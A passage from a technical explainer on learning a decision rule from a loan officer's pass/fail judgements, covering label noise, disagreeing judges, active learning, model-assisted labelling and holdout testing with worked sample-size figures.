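An average noise rate below 1/2 is therefore not enough. Angluin and Laird give an example, restated here with two types of application that make up 10% and 90% of arrivals. The officer's settled verdict is to pass both, but 60% of the marks on the rare type and 48% on the common type are wrong. The true rule disagrees with 49.2% of the marks. A rule that fails the rare type disagrees with only 47.2%, so the learner chooses that rule however many marks it is given.

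### Marks that someone gets wrong on purpose

Suppose a dishonest officer gives the wrong mark to half of the applications of one type, which makes up slightly more than 10% of arrivals. The learner receives equal numbers of passes and fails for that type, so it can only guess, and a wrong guess would miss the target of ε = 0.10. The officer needs to falsify only about 5% of all marks, and a million more marks produced in the same way would not help. Random mistakes on 5% of marks would multiply the number of marks required by only about 1.2 in Angluin and Laird's bound.

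In general, if someone can choose which marks to falsify and falsifies a share β of them, the bank can't guarantee an error below 2β. A bank that suspects up to 3% of its marks are deliberately wrong can't guarantee an error below 6%.

The damage depends on how much control the dishonest person has. If chance decides which 5% of marks they can change, and they can't change the applications, then every type still has about 95% correct marks and the learner can succeed. In a harsher model proposed by Valiant, chance still decides which judgements they control, a share β of the total, but they can replace the application as well as the mark, so they can direct all their false judgements at one type. If that type makes up a share ε of honest arrivals, true marks on it arrive at rate (1 − β)ε and false ones at rate β. These rates are equal when β = ε/(1 + ε), which is about 9.1% for ε = 0.10.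 Angluin and Laird cite a similar result by Kearns and Li that, for a very wide range of classes, no learner can succeed once β reaches ε.

### When judges disagree with each other

Two careful officers may disagree because they have different policies. One may distrust self-employed applicants while the other does not. If the bank pools their marks, their disagreement looks like noise, but all of it falls on one group of applicants.

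Repeated marks can separate the two causes. Suppose each officer agrees with their own earlier marks 95% of the time, but the officers agree with each other only 77% of the time. If their settled verdicts differ on a share D of applications, then

2A(between officers) − 1 = (2A(same officer) − 1) × (1 − 2D)

Here 0.54 = 0.90 × (1 − 2D), so D, the share of applications on which the officers' settled verdicts differ, is 0.2. Each officer's noise rate is less than 3%. If an officer always repeats the same mistake, this calculation includes it in their policy rather than in their noise.

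The bank then has to decide whose verdicts to predict. Learning one officer's verdicts is simplest, and the earlier formulas apply directly, but the guarantee covers only that officer. With D = 0.2, a function that predicts the first officer perfectly will be wrong about the second officer's settled verdict on 20% of applications.

Another option is to treat each judge's rule as an imperfect version of one correct rule. Zhang and Conitzer (2019), in *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents' Judgments*, study this model for finite classes and aim to find the correct rule exactly. They require a judge's rule to be closer on average to the correct rule than to any other, by a margin α. The total number of judgements is then of order log(|H|/δ)/α². If there are enough judges, each needs to make only one judgement. More judgements from the same judge would reveal that judge's rule more precisely,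 but not how it differs from the correct one.

The bank could pool all the marks and fit one rule, or learn each judge's rule separately and take a vote. Zhang and Conitzer compare these methods on a pass/fail exam with n true-or-false questions, which the judges grade without being sure of the right answers. Ignoring logarithms and holding the judges' reliability fixed, their upper bound on the number of judgements needed grows as n² for pooling and n^3.5 for voting. Voting has the higher bound because it must first learn every judge's rule. An algorithm designed for this problem checks whether exams that answer "true" to each question tend to pass, and the number of judgements it needs grows only in proportion to n. Because these are upper bounds, pooling and voting may need fewer judgements in practice.

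Zhang and Conitzer also prove that the learner needs a minimum number of judges even if it is given each judge's complete rule. A bank with three officers may have too few to average out their differences. They acknowledge that people can dispute whether a single correct rule exists, particularly in moral questions, and suggest treating such a rule as a useful fiction if necessary. For the self-employed applicants, the officers may disagree only because they have different appetites for risk, and the bank's managers would have to choose between them.

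A third option is to predict the decision of a panel. Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, consider panels of auditors who object when an algorithm treats two similar people too differently. The panel reports a violation if at least a chosen share of its members object, which can range from one member to all of them. Since the auditors' task is the same whatever the share, the bank could collect the marks once and try several thresholds.

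For any pair of people, the auditors can be ranked from strictest to most lenient, and the panel's decision always matches that of the auditor at a certain position in the ranking. Bechavod and Roth call this person the representative auditor. A different auditor may hold that position for another pair, so the panel's rule can be more complicated than any member's.

The same thing happens with loans. If three officers require at least four, five and six features respectively, their order of strictness never changes, so the majority decision always matches that of the officer who requires five. But if each officer requires a different feature, the majority's rule is not a conjunction, just as a vote among three learned conjunctions may not be one. The bank then needs a richer class of rules for the panel than for any one officer.

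The comparison model also no longer holds if the panel must be unanimous to pass an answer. When the officers split over an applicant, neither approval nor refusal gets three passes, so the panel fails both answers. If a single pass is enough, the panel passes both. With a majority vote among an odd number of officers, exactly one of the two answers passes, and the marks still show the panel's own decision.

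### Fresh applications or repeated marks

At η = 0.3, a bank needs fewer marks in total if it collects one per application than if it collects three and keeps the majority. The majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216, which lowers the noise factor from 6.25 to 3.10. But each application then takes three marks, so the factor for total marks is 3 × 3.10 = 9.3, compared with 6.25 for single marks on new applications.

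| Noise rate of one mark | Noise rate of a majority of three | Cost with single marks | Cost with majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 1.56 | 3.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.216 | 6.25 | 9.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 25 | 34.2 |

By this measure, taking the majority of three marks always requires at least a third more marks than using single marks. Asking for a third mark only when the first two differ reduces the average to 2.42 marks per application at η = 0.3, but the measure is still 7.5. The learner already combines marks from different applications when it fits a rule, so the bank doesn't need to make the judgement on each application reliable first.

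The comparison changes if applications take a lot of work to prepare. At η = 0.3, the two methods require the same total work when preparing an application takes about as much work as judging it once. If preparation takes more work than that, using majorities requires less work overall. Majorities also make sense if the bank has run out of fresh applications, provided the repeated marks are independent.

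If the bank wants to predict the majority verdict of three particular officers, each of whom is consistent, it should ask all three to judge each application. If it asks one at random, it gets the minority view up to a third of the time. For a class of rules that includes the majority's rule and is the same size as the class of conjunctions, asking one at random takes up to 2,445 marks by the direct-comparison bound. Asking all three gives the majority's verdict exactly, so 140 applications and 420 marks are enough.

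With a large crowd, the bank can look for the most reliable judges. Heinecke and Reyzin first take majority votes on a small set of items, then use these answers to identify good judges, who label the remaining items. They suggest this for crowds that contain a few experts who are hard to screen for in advance, such as people who can recognise cat breeds.

Searching for an expert judge is worthwhile only if the main job is large enough. Suppose the crowd's average noise rate is 0.3 and one expert's rate is 0.05. By Heinecke and Reyzin's bound on majority votes, 67 judges per application are enough to make each answer at least 99% reliable, so a test set of 50 applications takes 3,350 marks. For conjunctions at ε = 0.10, using the expert reduces the main job from 1,675 marks to 248, which saves fewer marks than the search takes. At ε = 0.01, it reduces the main job from 16,748 marks to 2,479,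 which saves far more than the search takes.

### Ambiguity that more labels cannot remove

All these methods need marks that carry some information about what the bank wants to know, but marks may not resolve an ambiguity in the instructions. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) studies this problem for language models that label data according to written instructions. For example, an instruction to label comments as toxic or safe leaves open whether a sarcastic insult is toxic. The model may settle on one reading, but its labels would be the same whichever reading the writer intended.

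Suppose two readings give different labels to a share D of comments. On each of these comments, any prediction is wrong under one of the readings. A learner's error rates under the two readings therefore add up to at least D, so the larger is at least D/2. If the readings disagree on sarcastic insults, which make up 12% of comments, no learner can guarantee an expected error below 6% under both readings. More labels don't change this, because they have the same distribution under either reading. Tossing a coin to choose a reading achieves the minimum without any labels.

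Jabbari and colleagues derive the same limit when noise makes two rules indistinguishable. Anahtarci adds a way to estimate this limit for a particular model and prompt. A label counts as admissible for an input if the model gives it at least a chosen probability, such as 0.2. The method measures how often two or more labels are admissible, subtracts a margin for sampling error and halves the result.

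Anahtarci tried this on Qwen 2.5-3B, a small language model, with 100 inputs and 90% confidence. For one moderation prompt, both labels were admissible on 29% of inputs. Subtracting a margin of 12.2 percentage points and halving gives a minimum worst-case error of 8.4%. Two control tasks with exact rules gave zero, as they should. A paraphrase of the moderation prompt also gave zero, because the model put nearly all its probability on one label. The new wording removed the model's uncertainty but didn't necessarily make the task unambiguous.

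The 8.4% also measures only one model's uncertainty about one prompt, and may not reflect how people would read that prompt. The calculation allows the intended label to switch between readings from one comment to the next, whereas a person would normally stick to one reading. Anahtarci wrote out two readings and tested whether the labels they produced were admissible. The test could not rule out that the labels were inadmissible on as many as 49% of inputs, so the 8.4% doesn't carry over to those readings.

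The general limit applies to the bank only if it wants something other than the officer's own judgements. Suppose it asks the officer to pass "reasonable" answers, which could mean only the decision the officer would have made or any decision they could defend. If the officer consistently follows one reading, a learner can predict their judgements as accurately as before. But if the bank meant the other reading, more judgements will teach the learner the wrong standard more precisely. If the officer switches between readings, their judgements will look noisy, and clearer instructions may help more than extra judgements. The bank can show the officer a few applications on which the readings differ and say which answers it wants them to pass.

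## Reducing the number of judgements

The sample sizes so far assume that the officer marks randomly chosen applications, but the bank learns nothing new from many of those marks. If the officer approves anyone with enough features, and has already approved someone with five, marking an applicant with eight adds no information. A learning algorithm that selects which applications the officer marks can skip such cases.

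### Choosing which applications to show

Suppose the bank can place its applications evenly along a scale from 0 to 1, and the officer approves everything above an unknown threshold. The bank can turn any score into such a scale by ranking its unmarked applications, which requires no marks. The learner sets its threshold at the lowest score the officer has approved. If the officer marks random applications, the learner's error exceeds 0.10 only if none of them falls in the tenth of the scale just above the true threshold. It takes 29 marks to bring the chance of that below 5% (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

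Binary search needs far fewer judgements than random marking. The learner asks about the middle of the scale, then repeatedly asks about the middle of whichever part contains the threshold. Four questions narrow the threshold to a sixteenth of the scale, so the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.0625. At ε = 0.01, binary search takes seven questions, compared with 299 for random marking.

This advantage can disappear for linear rules. Wang and Dughmi (2026) explain why in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, using points on a curve. Suppose that two numbers, such as income and debt, describe each applicant, and that 99 types of applicant lie around a circle, each making up slightly more than 1% of arrivals. A straight line can separate any one type from the rest, so the officer might refuse everyone or approve only one type, which could be any of the 99.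 To reduce the error to 1%, the bank has to find the approved type if there is one. Each refusal rules out only one type, so the bank may have to ask about nearly all 99.

The star number is a general measure of this obstacle. It is the size of the largest set of applications for which the class contains a rule and, for each application in the set, a variant of that rule that changes the answer on that application and no other in the set. Thresholds have a star number of 2. Wang and Dughmi cite Hanneke and Yang's result that the number of chosen questions needed grows with ln(1/ε) if the star number is finite, and at least in proportion to 1/ε if it is infinite.

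That result covers a learner that picks from a pool of real applications. If the bank may invent applications, linear rules on two numbers can again be learned from few judgements. A linear rule that approves one type on the circle also approves points farther out in the same direction, so asking about a point far outside the circle shows roughly which half contains the approved type. Inventing applications doesn't help with intervals, because a narrow band of approved scores can lie between any two scores the learner asks about. Invented cases can also look unnatural to the person judging them, so researchers have often thought them impractical.

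### The disagreement coefficient

Even without a binary search, a learner can skip judgements it can already predict. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany*, by Huang, Li and colleagues, builds on a simple method that keeps every rule consistent with the officer's marks so far. The officer marks an application only if the remaining rules disagree on it, and the learner then discards the rules that were wrong. It stops when the remaining rules disagree on at most a share ε of applications, because any of them is then accurate enough.

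The saving depends on how quickly the disputed region shrinks, which the disagreement coefficient, θ, measures. It is defined using all the rules that differ from the officer's on at most a share r of applications. If s is the share of applications on which at least one of these rules differs from the officer's, then θ is the largest value of s/r over all values of r.

For thresholds on the even scale, rules within r of the officer's can differ from it only on a stretch of length r on either side of the officer's threshold, so θ is 2. If the officer instead approves a band covering 1% of the scale, θ is about 100, because once r passes 0.01, the nearby rules include tiny bands anywhere on the scale, and for every application at least one of these rules differs from the officer's. θ is similar for an officer who refuses all 99 types on the circle. Linear rules can also have a small θ. For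 rules with no constant term and k features spread evenly over a sphere, *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) puts θ within a factor of four of π√k when r is small. For ten features, π√k is about 10.

For a class of VC dimension d, the number of questions is at most of order

θ × (d ln θ + ln(ln(1/ε)/δ)) × ln(1/ε)

The number of judgements needed on randomly chosen outputs grows with 1/ε, so the saving is large when θ is small and disappears when θ is close to 1/ε. A large θ does not rule out a saving by some other method, though. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, point out that the usual algorithms with bounds of this kind are inefficient on some inputs, and they design one that competes with the best possible algorithm for the given class and distribution.

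### How noise limits the saving

Binary search is sensitive to wrong marks. If one mark in ten is wrong, all four marks are right only 66% of the time, and a wrong first mark discards the half of the scale that contains the threshold. Taking the majority of five independent marks at each step reduces the chance of any wrong turn to about 3.4%. That takes 20 marks, fewer than the 29 needed with randomly chosen applications and an officer who makes no mistakes. If the officer always repeats the same mistake on the same application, the bank can use five different applications with nearly equal scores at each step.

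Chosen questions also tend to be the ones that the officer finds hardest, because they lie near the boundary between approval and refusal. Some judges will answer "don't know". Huang and colleagues model a judge who cannot label one kind of case until they have seen enough examples, and who then suddenly decides how to label all cases of that kind. In one of their examples, the judge must decide whether a web page about basketball jerseys counts as a page about basketball. If each such question has a 10% chance of prompting a decision, waiting for the decision adds about 131 questions to their bound at δ = 0.05. The bound also includes the questions needed to learn the cases that the judge can already label.

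When no rule in the class fits perfectly, choosing which outputs to judge still reduces the number of judgements needed, but no longer exponentially. With judgements of randomly chosen outputs, the leading term in that number is of order d × L*/ε², where L* is the error of the best rule. Hanneke, in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proves that choosing the outputs reduces this term to order d × L*²/ε² for every class. Earlier general bounds included an extra factor, such as the disagreement coefficient, so they showed a benefit only for some classes.

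Ignoring constants, the term falls from 2,500d to 625d if L* is 0.25 and ε is 0.01, and from 1,250d to 25d if L* is 0.02 and ε is 0.004. In both cases, halving ε still quadruples the term.

### Comparisons, selections and rankings

A yes/no mark carries at most one bit of information, and the officer may be able to give more. In a comparison question, the bank shows the officer two applications and asks which is stronger. If the officer would approve the weaker one, the bank can infer that they would also approve the stronger one.

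Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2020), in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, show that linear rules need both comparisons and choice. They consider cases spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. With chosen labels alone, the number of questions grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1)), which is close to 1/ε when d is large. With comparisons on random cases, it still grows at least as fast as 1/ε. A learner that chooses its questions and can ask for both labels and comparisons needs only about

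(d + log(1/δ)) × log(1/ε)

questions, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors.

This result holds for log-concave distributions, a family that includes the bell curve and uniform distributions over convex shapes. The learner must also know the distribution exactly, unless it is centred and has the same spread in every direction. Ten yes/no features do not have a log-concave distribution, so the bank cannot rely on this guarantee. The officer's comparisons must follow the same underlying score as their decisions. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to judges who sometimes make mistakes in both comparisons and pass/fail decisions.

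A single question can also cover a whole group of cases. In *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (2024), the learner asks whether every case in a set has a given label. On the circle, asking "would you refuse all fifty of these?" roughly halves the candidates, so seven questions replace nearly 99 about single cases. But the officer still has to read the fifty applications.

The time per question therefore matters as much as the number of questions. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both on a task that classifies words as positive or negative. Their learner fitted a linear rule to 300-number descriptions of the words and chose which words to ask about. The program simulated annotators by drawing a score for each word from the spread of scores that real people had given it. A selection question asked for the most positive or most negative of four words,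 and that word's label. A ranking question asked for the order of all four words and the point where the positive ones ended.

The researchers separately timed crowd workers and kept answers from 83 participants for selection questions and 63 for ranking. The last column below shows the modelled time per question multiplied by the number of questions.

| Question | Interactions to reach 75% accuracy | Seconds per question | Total time |
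|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.37 | 95 minutes |
| Select one of four and label it | 468 | 6.5 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the dividing point | 191 | 17.3 | 55 minutes |

Ranking cuts the number of questions by 85% but the time by only 42%, a slightly smaller time saving than selection gives. Longer rankings did better. Of the question types and list lengths that Martín-Urcelay and colleagues considered, ranking ten words gave the most information per second, and it cut the learning time by more than 57%.

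These savings may not carry over to loans, because a word takes a moment to read and an application takes minutes. If reading takes nearly all the time, the 468 selections from sets of four require reading 1,872 applications, more than the 1,310 for plain labels. The 191 rankings require reading 764. An accuracy of 75% is also well below the bank's target of 90%.

### Asking about acceptability directly

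Invented questions cause fewer problems when the person is judging a mixture, because any mixture of real options is itself a real option. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) studies a developer who has several versions of an AI system and sends each request to one of them at random. A stakeholder accepts or rejects the proposed proportions, which the paper calls a lottery.

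In one example, a cautious chatbot gives harmful replies to 0.1% of risky prompts and refuses 15% of harmless requests. A permissive version has rates of 0.9% and 3%. A safety team that allows harmful replies to at most 0.5% of risky prompts accepts any lottery between the two that uses the cautious version at least half the time. A developer who doesn't know this limit can use binary search to find the cut-off to within one percentage point with seven pass/fail questions.

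The stakeholder first judges each of the m versions alone. The learner then searches between accepted and rejected versions until it has m − 1 points on the boundary, which usually determine the rest of it. This takes on the order of m log(1/ε) judgements, where ε is the precision of the stakeholder's scores and threshold, not an error rate. No method that recovers the whole boundary can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

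The method assumes that the acceptable lotteries are those on one side of a flat boundary (a half-space). This is exactly true for a limit on one average rate but fails for someone with two limits. For example, a customer who wants at most 0.5% harmful replies and at most 10% refusals accepts only lotteries that use the cautious version between 50% and 58% of the time. This customer rejects each version on its own, so the search has no accepted version to start from. The basic method also assumes exact answers, so it suits an automated test with a fixed pass mark better than a person whose answers vary near the limit.

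The bank could use this method if the officer judged whole policies, such as sending 70% of applications to one program and 30% to another. The bank would learn which policies the officer accepts, but not which individual decisions.

### Showing more suspected failures

If the officer fails only 2% of the classifier's answers, guaranteeing that a learned conjunction catches four-fifths of the failures takes 3,496 marks on randomly chosen answers, and only about 70 of those marks are fails. Suppose the bank has a warning sign, such as disagreement between the classifier and a second program, that flags 10% of applications, including 80% of the failures. The failure rate is then 16% among flagged applications and 0.44% among the rest. If half of the marks go to each group, the bank can expect 70 fails from 851 marks.

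The batch no longer resembles the applications that arrive, so the learner has to weight each mark by its group's share of arrivals divided by the group's share of the batch. Flagged applications count 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 each, and the others count 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Without the weights, the failure rate would appear to be 8%, and the learner would accept too many false alarms to catch a few more failures. The weights matter only when no rule fits every mark, because the learner then has to trade one mistake against another.

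Oversampling saves judgements only if the warning sign predicts mistakes well. If a bad rule's mistakes all fall on flagged applications, each judgement is five times as likely to expose the rule, so the bank needs only a fifth as many. But if the mistakes all fall on unflagged applications, the bank needs 1.8 times as many judgements as it would without oversampling. The bank must also give every type of application some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for a type that the officer never sees.

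### Letting a model label the easy cases

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) divides the labelling between a model and an expert. The bank has a fixed batch of applications and wants a pass/fail mark for each one. The model predicts each mark and gives it an uncertainty score. The officer marks a random sample, which shows how often the model is wrong at different levels of uncertainty. The bank then sets an uncertainty cut-off, keeps the model's marks below it and sends the other applications to the officer.

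The bank chooses the cut-off by raising it step by step. At each step, it calculates an upper confidence limit on the share of the whole batch that the model would mislabel, and stops before the limit exceeds ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, at most a share ε of the finished marks then differ from those the officer would have given.

The bank tries many cut-offs but does not need a union bound. Raising the cut-off can only add mistakes by the model, so there is a lowest cut-off at which the true error exceeds ε. The procedure goes wrong only if it accepts that cut-off, which requires the confidence limit there to be below the true error. This happens with probability at most δ.

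The guarantee holds even if the model's uncertainty scores are inaccurate, though poor scores reduce the saving. Candès and colleagues report saving between 14% and 60% of the expert labels on tasks that include annotating text with language models and labelling images with vision models. Earlier, Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues derived bounds on how much human-labelled data such a system needs to set its threshold.

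The guarantee covers the batch, not future applications. If the bank trains a predictor on the finished marks, the model's mistakes may all fall on one type of applicant, and they can do as much damage as deliberately falsified marks. If 3% of the marks are wrong, these errors can use up 6 of the 10 percentage points allowed by the target of ε = 0.10, leaving only 4 for the difference between the batch and new applications.

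*Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (2015) deals with this problem during training. Its example is a medical resident who labels images cheaply and a physician who labels them reliably. A second predictor learns where the two are likely to disagree and sends those cases to the physician. If it misses some disagreements, the resident's mistakes bias the final classifier however much data there is. The method therefore trains this predictor to miss very few, even if it sends the physician some cases that the resident would have labelled correctly.

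### A plan for the loan example

Suppose the officer marks reliably and the bank is confident that the officer's rule is a conjunction. Random marking takes 140 judgements. The bank can use fewer if it shows random applications only until the officer approves one or has refused 29. If the officer approves more than 10% of applicants, the chance of finding no approvals in 29 is below 5%. If the officer approves 10% or fewer and the bank finds none, it can predict that the officer refuses everyone and be wrong about at most 10% of applicants.

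Once the bank has an approved application, it changes one feature at a time, runs the altered application through the classifier and asks the officer to mark the answer. If the officer would still approve the application, the rule ignores that feature; otherwise, the rule requires its original value. The bank can learn the whole rule from ten of these judgements, so the plan takes at most 39 judgements in total. With random applications, any learner needs at least 43 judgements in the worst case.

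| Target error | Random marks | Search and ten altered applications, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 140 | 39 |
| 0.01 | 1,399 | 309 |
| 0.004 | 3,496 | 758 |

Most of the judgements in the last column are used to find the first approval. If the officer approves half of all applicants, this takes two tries on average, and the bank needs about a dozen judgements whatever the target. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) gives a bound with the same two parts for linear rules on normally distributed features. One part covers finding an example of the rarer answer, and the other grows with d and only logarithmically with 1/ε.

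If one mark in ten is wrong, the ten answers about altered applications are all correct only 35% of the time. To find an approved application, the bank can search up to 42 random ones, checking each apparent approval with the majority of seven more independent marks. It can then use the majority of nine marks for each altered application. If the officer approves one applicant in ten, this takes about 115 marks on average, compared with 350 marks on random applications.

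The plan does not detect when the officer's rule is not a conjunction. In the earlier example, the officer accepts either cleared debts or collateral. If the first approved applicant has both, the officer still approves when either one is removed, so the bank concludes that neither matters and that the officer approves everyone. But the officer rejects the 25% of applicants who have neither. Judging eleven more applicants at random would reveal at least one mistake with 96% probability, so the bank should use some of the judgements it saves for this check.

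If the officer's decisions depend on covering letters, there may be no rule on the ten features that is good enough. A bank with a backlog of 10,000 applications could then use the method of Candès and colleagues, which needs no hypothesis class, with a language model that reads the applications in full. With the reductions they report, the officer would still have to mark between 4,000 and 8,600 applications.

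## Checking the learned function on fresh judgements

The sample sizes so far cover every function the learner might choose. Once the bank has a finished function, it only needs to know that function's error. It can estimate this by counting the function's mistakes on a holdout set of randomly chosen judgements that the learner never saw.

Because the bank fixes the function before looking at the holdout, each judgement is like a toss of the same biased coin. Hsu (2023) explains in *Some uses of the binomial distribution* that a function with true error θ makes a binomially distributed number of mistakes on m judgements, with mean mθ and variance mθ(1 − θ). This distribution doesn't depend on the hypothesis class or its VC dimension. Langford (2005) notes in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* that the only unverifiable assumption is that the cases are independent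 draws from the right distribution.

A holdout test therefore usually needs far fewer judgements than a bound computed in advance. At ε = 0.10, the advance bounds require 140 judgements for conjunctions, 617 for linear rules and 5,786 for 50-token prompts, while a function from any of these classes can pass a holdout test with 29.

The 29 judgements are in addition to those used for training, and the learner might have benefited from training on them too. Langford mentions learning problems in which returning the held-out cases to the training set would cut the error from 50% to zero. On some small data sets, Langford also got a tighter limit on the error from a bound on the training data than from a test on a fifth of the cases. The bank can't tell beforehand whether its function will pass. A pass would support only this function, not the general bound that gave the training size.

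### How many judgements the test takes

The simplest test requires a perfect score. A function with error ε or more predicts m random judgements correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. Setting this equal to δ gives

m ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, m is 299, so 299 correct predictions in a row support an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence. Langford's simpler formula, ln(1/δ)/ε, gives 300.

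A good function can easily fail this test, since one with a true error of 0.5%, half the limit, gets all 299 judgements right only 22% of the time. The bank can allow for this by planning a larger test. At most one mistake in 473 judgements, or at most two in 628, would support the same conclusion. But the bank must choose the test in advance. If it sees one mistake in 299 and then continues to 473, a function with an error of exactly 1% has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

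If the bank wants to estimate the error to within t, rather than show that it is below a limit, it can apply Hoeffding's inequality to its one function. Setting the inequality's limit of 2e^(−2mt²) equal to δ gives

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

For t = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is 738 judgements. An accuracy of ±0.01 takes 18,445.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, an error near 50%, where the number of mistakes varies most. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses the observed error. After k mistakes, its upper end is the largest true error at which the probability of k or fewer mistakes is at least δ/2. Its lower end is the smallest true error at which the probability of k or more mistakes is at least δ/2. In Langford's example, a function makes 38 mistakes in 100. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a range of 26% to 50%, and the exact interval is 30% to 47%.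 The exact interval improves more on Hoeffding's range when the function is accurate. With 37 mistakes in 738, Hoeffding's range at 95% confidence is about 0% to 10%, while the exact interval is about 3.6% to 6.8%.

Langford warns against the common shortcut of using the observed error plus or minus two standard deviations as a confidence interval. If a function makes no mistakes on the fresh judgements, this interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that even a few correct predictions prove the function perfect.

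### When the holdout marks are noisy

If the officer sometimes clicks the wrong button, even a perfect function will disagree with some of the holdout marks. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites estimates that about 5% of labels in real data sets are wrong. The zero-mistake test is useless in that case, but the bank can correct the observed error if it has estimated the noise rate η from repeated marks. Rearranging the earlier formula for observed error gives

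true error = (observed error − η) / (1 − 2η)

At η = 0.1, an observed disagreement of 18% means a true error of (0.18 − 0.1)/0.8, or 10%. Dividing by 0.8 also magnifies the sampling error, so an accuracy of ±0.05 takes 1,153 judgements instead of 738. Both figures assume η is known exactly. If η were really 0.13, the same 18% would mean a true error of 6.8%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies a more general version, published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978, to language-model graders. This version allows different error rates for good and bad answers. If the grader passes a share q₁ of the good answers, fails a share q₀ of the bad ones, and passes a share p of all answers, then the true share of good answers is (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

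The correction can be far off when the function makes its errors on the same cases the officer finds difficult. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) shows that the observed error depends on how a function's accuracy varies with the noise rate, and that the simple formula holds when the noise is uniform. For example, a function may be wrong on 10% of applications, all of them borderline, where the officer's noise rate is 40%. If the noise rate elsewhere is 6.7%, the average is still 10%. The function disagrees with only 12% of the marks, and the formula gives a true error of 2.5% instead of 10%. To avoid this, the bank can have the officer judge the holdout cases again without seeing the function's predictions.

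### Counting false passes and false fails

A single error rate can hide the mistakes that matter most. A false pass is an answer that the function predicts the officer would pass but the officer fails, and a false fail is the reverse. Suppose the officer fails 2% of the classifier's answers and the holdout of 738 contains 15 failures. If the function misses six of them and wrongly predicts a fail for nine good answers, its overall error rate is 2%, the same as that of a function that always predicts a pass. But it catches 60% of the failures and wrongly flags only 1.2% of the good answers.

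The bank knows the second of these rates much more precisely than the first. With six misses out of 15 failures, the exact 95% interval for the share of failures missed runs from 16% to 68%. The number of failures in a holdout is also uncertain. By the binomial formula, 738 judgements contain 14.8 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 3.8, so a count from 7 to 22 would be unsurprising.

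| Officer fails | Expected failures in 738 judgements | Highest plausible miss rate if the function catches them all |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 59 | 5% |
| 2% | 15 | 18% |
| 0.5% | 4 | 53% |

The last column applies the zero-mistake test to the failures alone, at 95% confidence. To show that it misses fewer than 20% of failures, the function must catch 14 out of 14. At a failure rate of 2%, finding 14 failures takes about 700 random judgements. The bank can find them sooner by oversampling suspicious applications, but it must then weight the results as it does in training.

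### Testing several functions on one holdout

If the bank tests 20 functions on the same 100 judgements and keeps the best, that function's score overstates its accuracy. For example, if each function has a true error of 10% and they make their mistakes independently, there is about a 70% chance that at least one makes five or fewer mistakes, a measured error of 5% or less.

When the bank has fixed all 20 functions in advance, the union bound corrects for testing more than one, as it does for a finite class. Replacing δ with δ/20 raises the number of judgements needed from 738 to 1,337 for an accuracy of ±0.05, and from 299 to 597 for the perfect-score test at ε = 0.01.

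The correction no longer works if the bank uses each result to design the next function. In the extreme case, someone who knows which applications are in the holdout, but not their marks, could change one prediction at a time and see whether the score goes up or down. After 738 changes they would know every mark, and could write a function that scores perfectly on the holdout but has learned nothing about other applications.

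Ordinary data analysis can have a similar effect. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst working with 10,000 features and random labels, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate. The analyst kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training set and the holdout, then combined 500 of them by vote. The resulting classifier appeared over 63% accurate on the holdout of 10,000 cases.

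In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) state that when k functions are fixed in advance and tested on the same n cases, the largest gap between observed and true accuracy grows like √(log k / n). The gap can grow like √(k/n) if each function is chosen using the results of earlier ones. They also show that yes/no problems, which include pass/fail judgements, are more prone to overfitting from reused test cases than problems with many possible answers.

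The bank could collect a new holdout for every function. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) puts this at 20 sets of 1,337 judgements for 20 functions, or about 26,700 in total. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, use fresh samples in this way to replace a neural network with a small, readable model. They test whether the model agrees with the network, and go back to the learner if it doesn't. Fresh samples take them little effort because the network labels them automatically, whereas the bank would need the officer to judge each one.

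A solution that needs fewer judgements is to reveal less to developers. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let developers learn only whether each new function beats the best so far. The holdout can then influence the next function only through a string of yes/no answers. With at most T tests, the functions up to the jth improvement depend on where the earlier improvements fell. The first function always counts as an improvement, so there are only C(T − 1, j − 1) possibilities, and the union bound covers all of them. If the bank allows 20 tests and stops at the third improvement, 1,986 judgements give an accuracy of ±0.05. That is about 50% more than 20 functions fixed in advance would need, and far fewer than 26,700.

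The bank may want more than one score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) finds that with a fixed number of criteria, such as false passes and false fails, the holdout size still needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of tests. As the number of criteria increases, the required size rises towards the square root of the number of tests.

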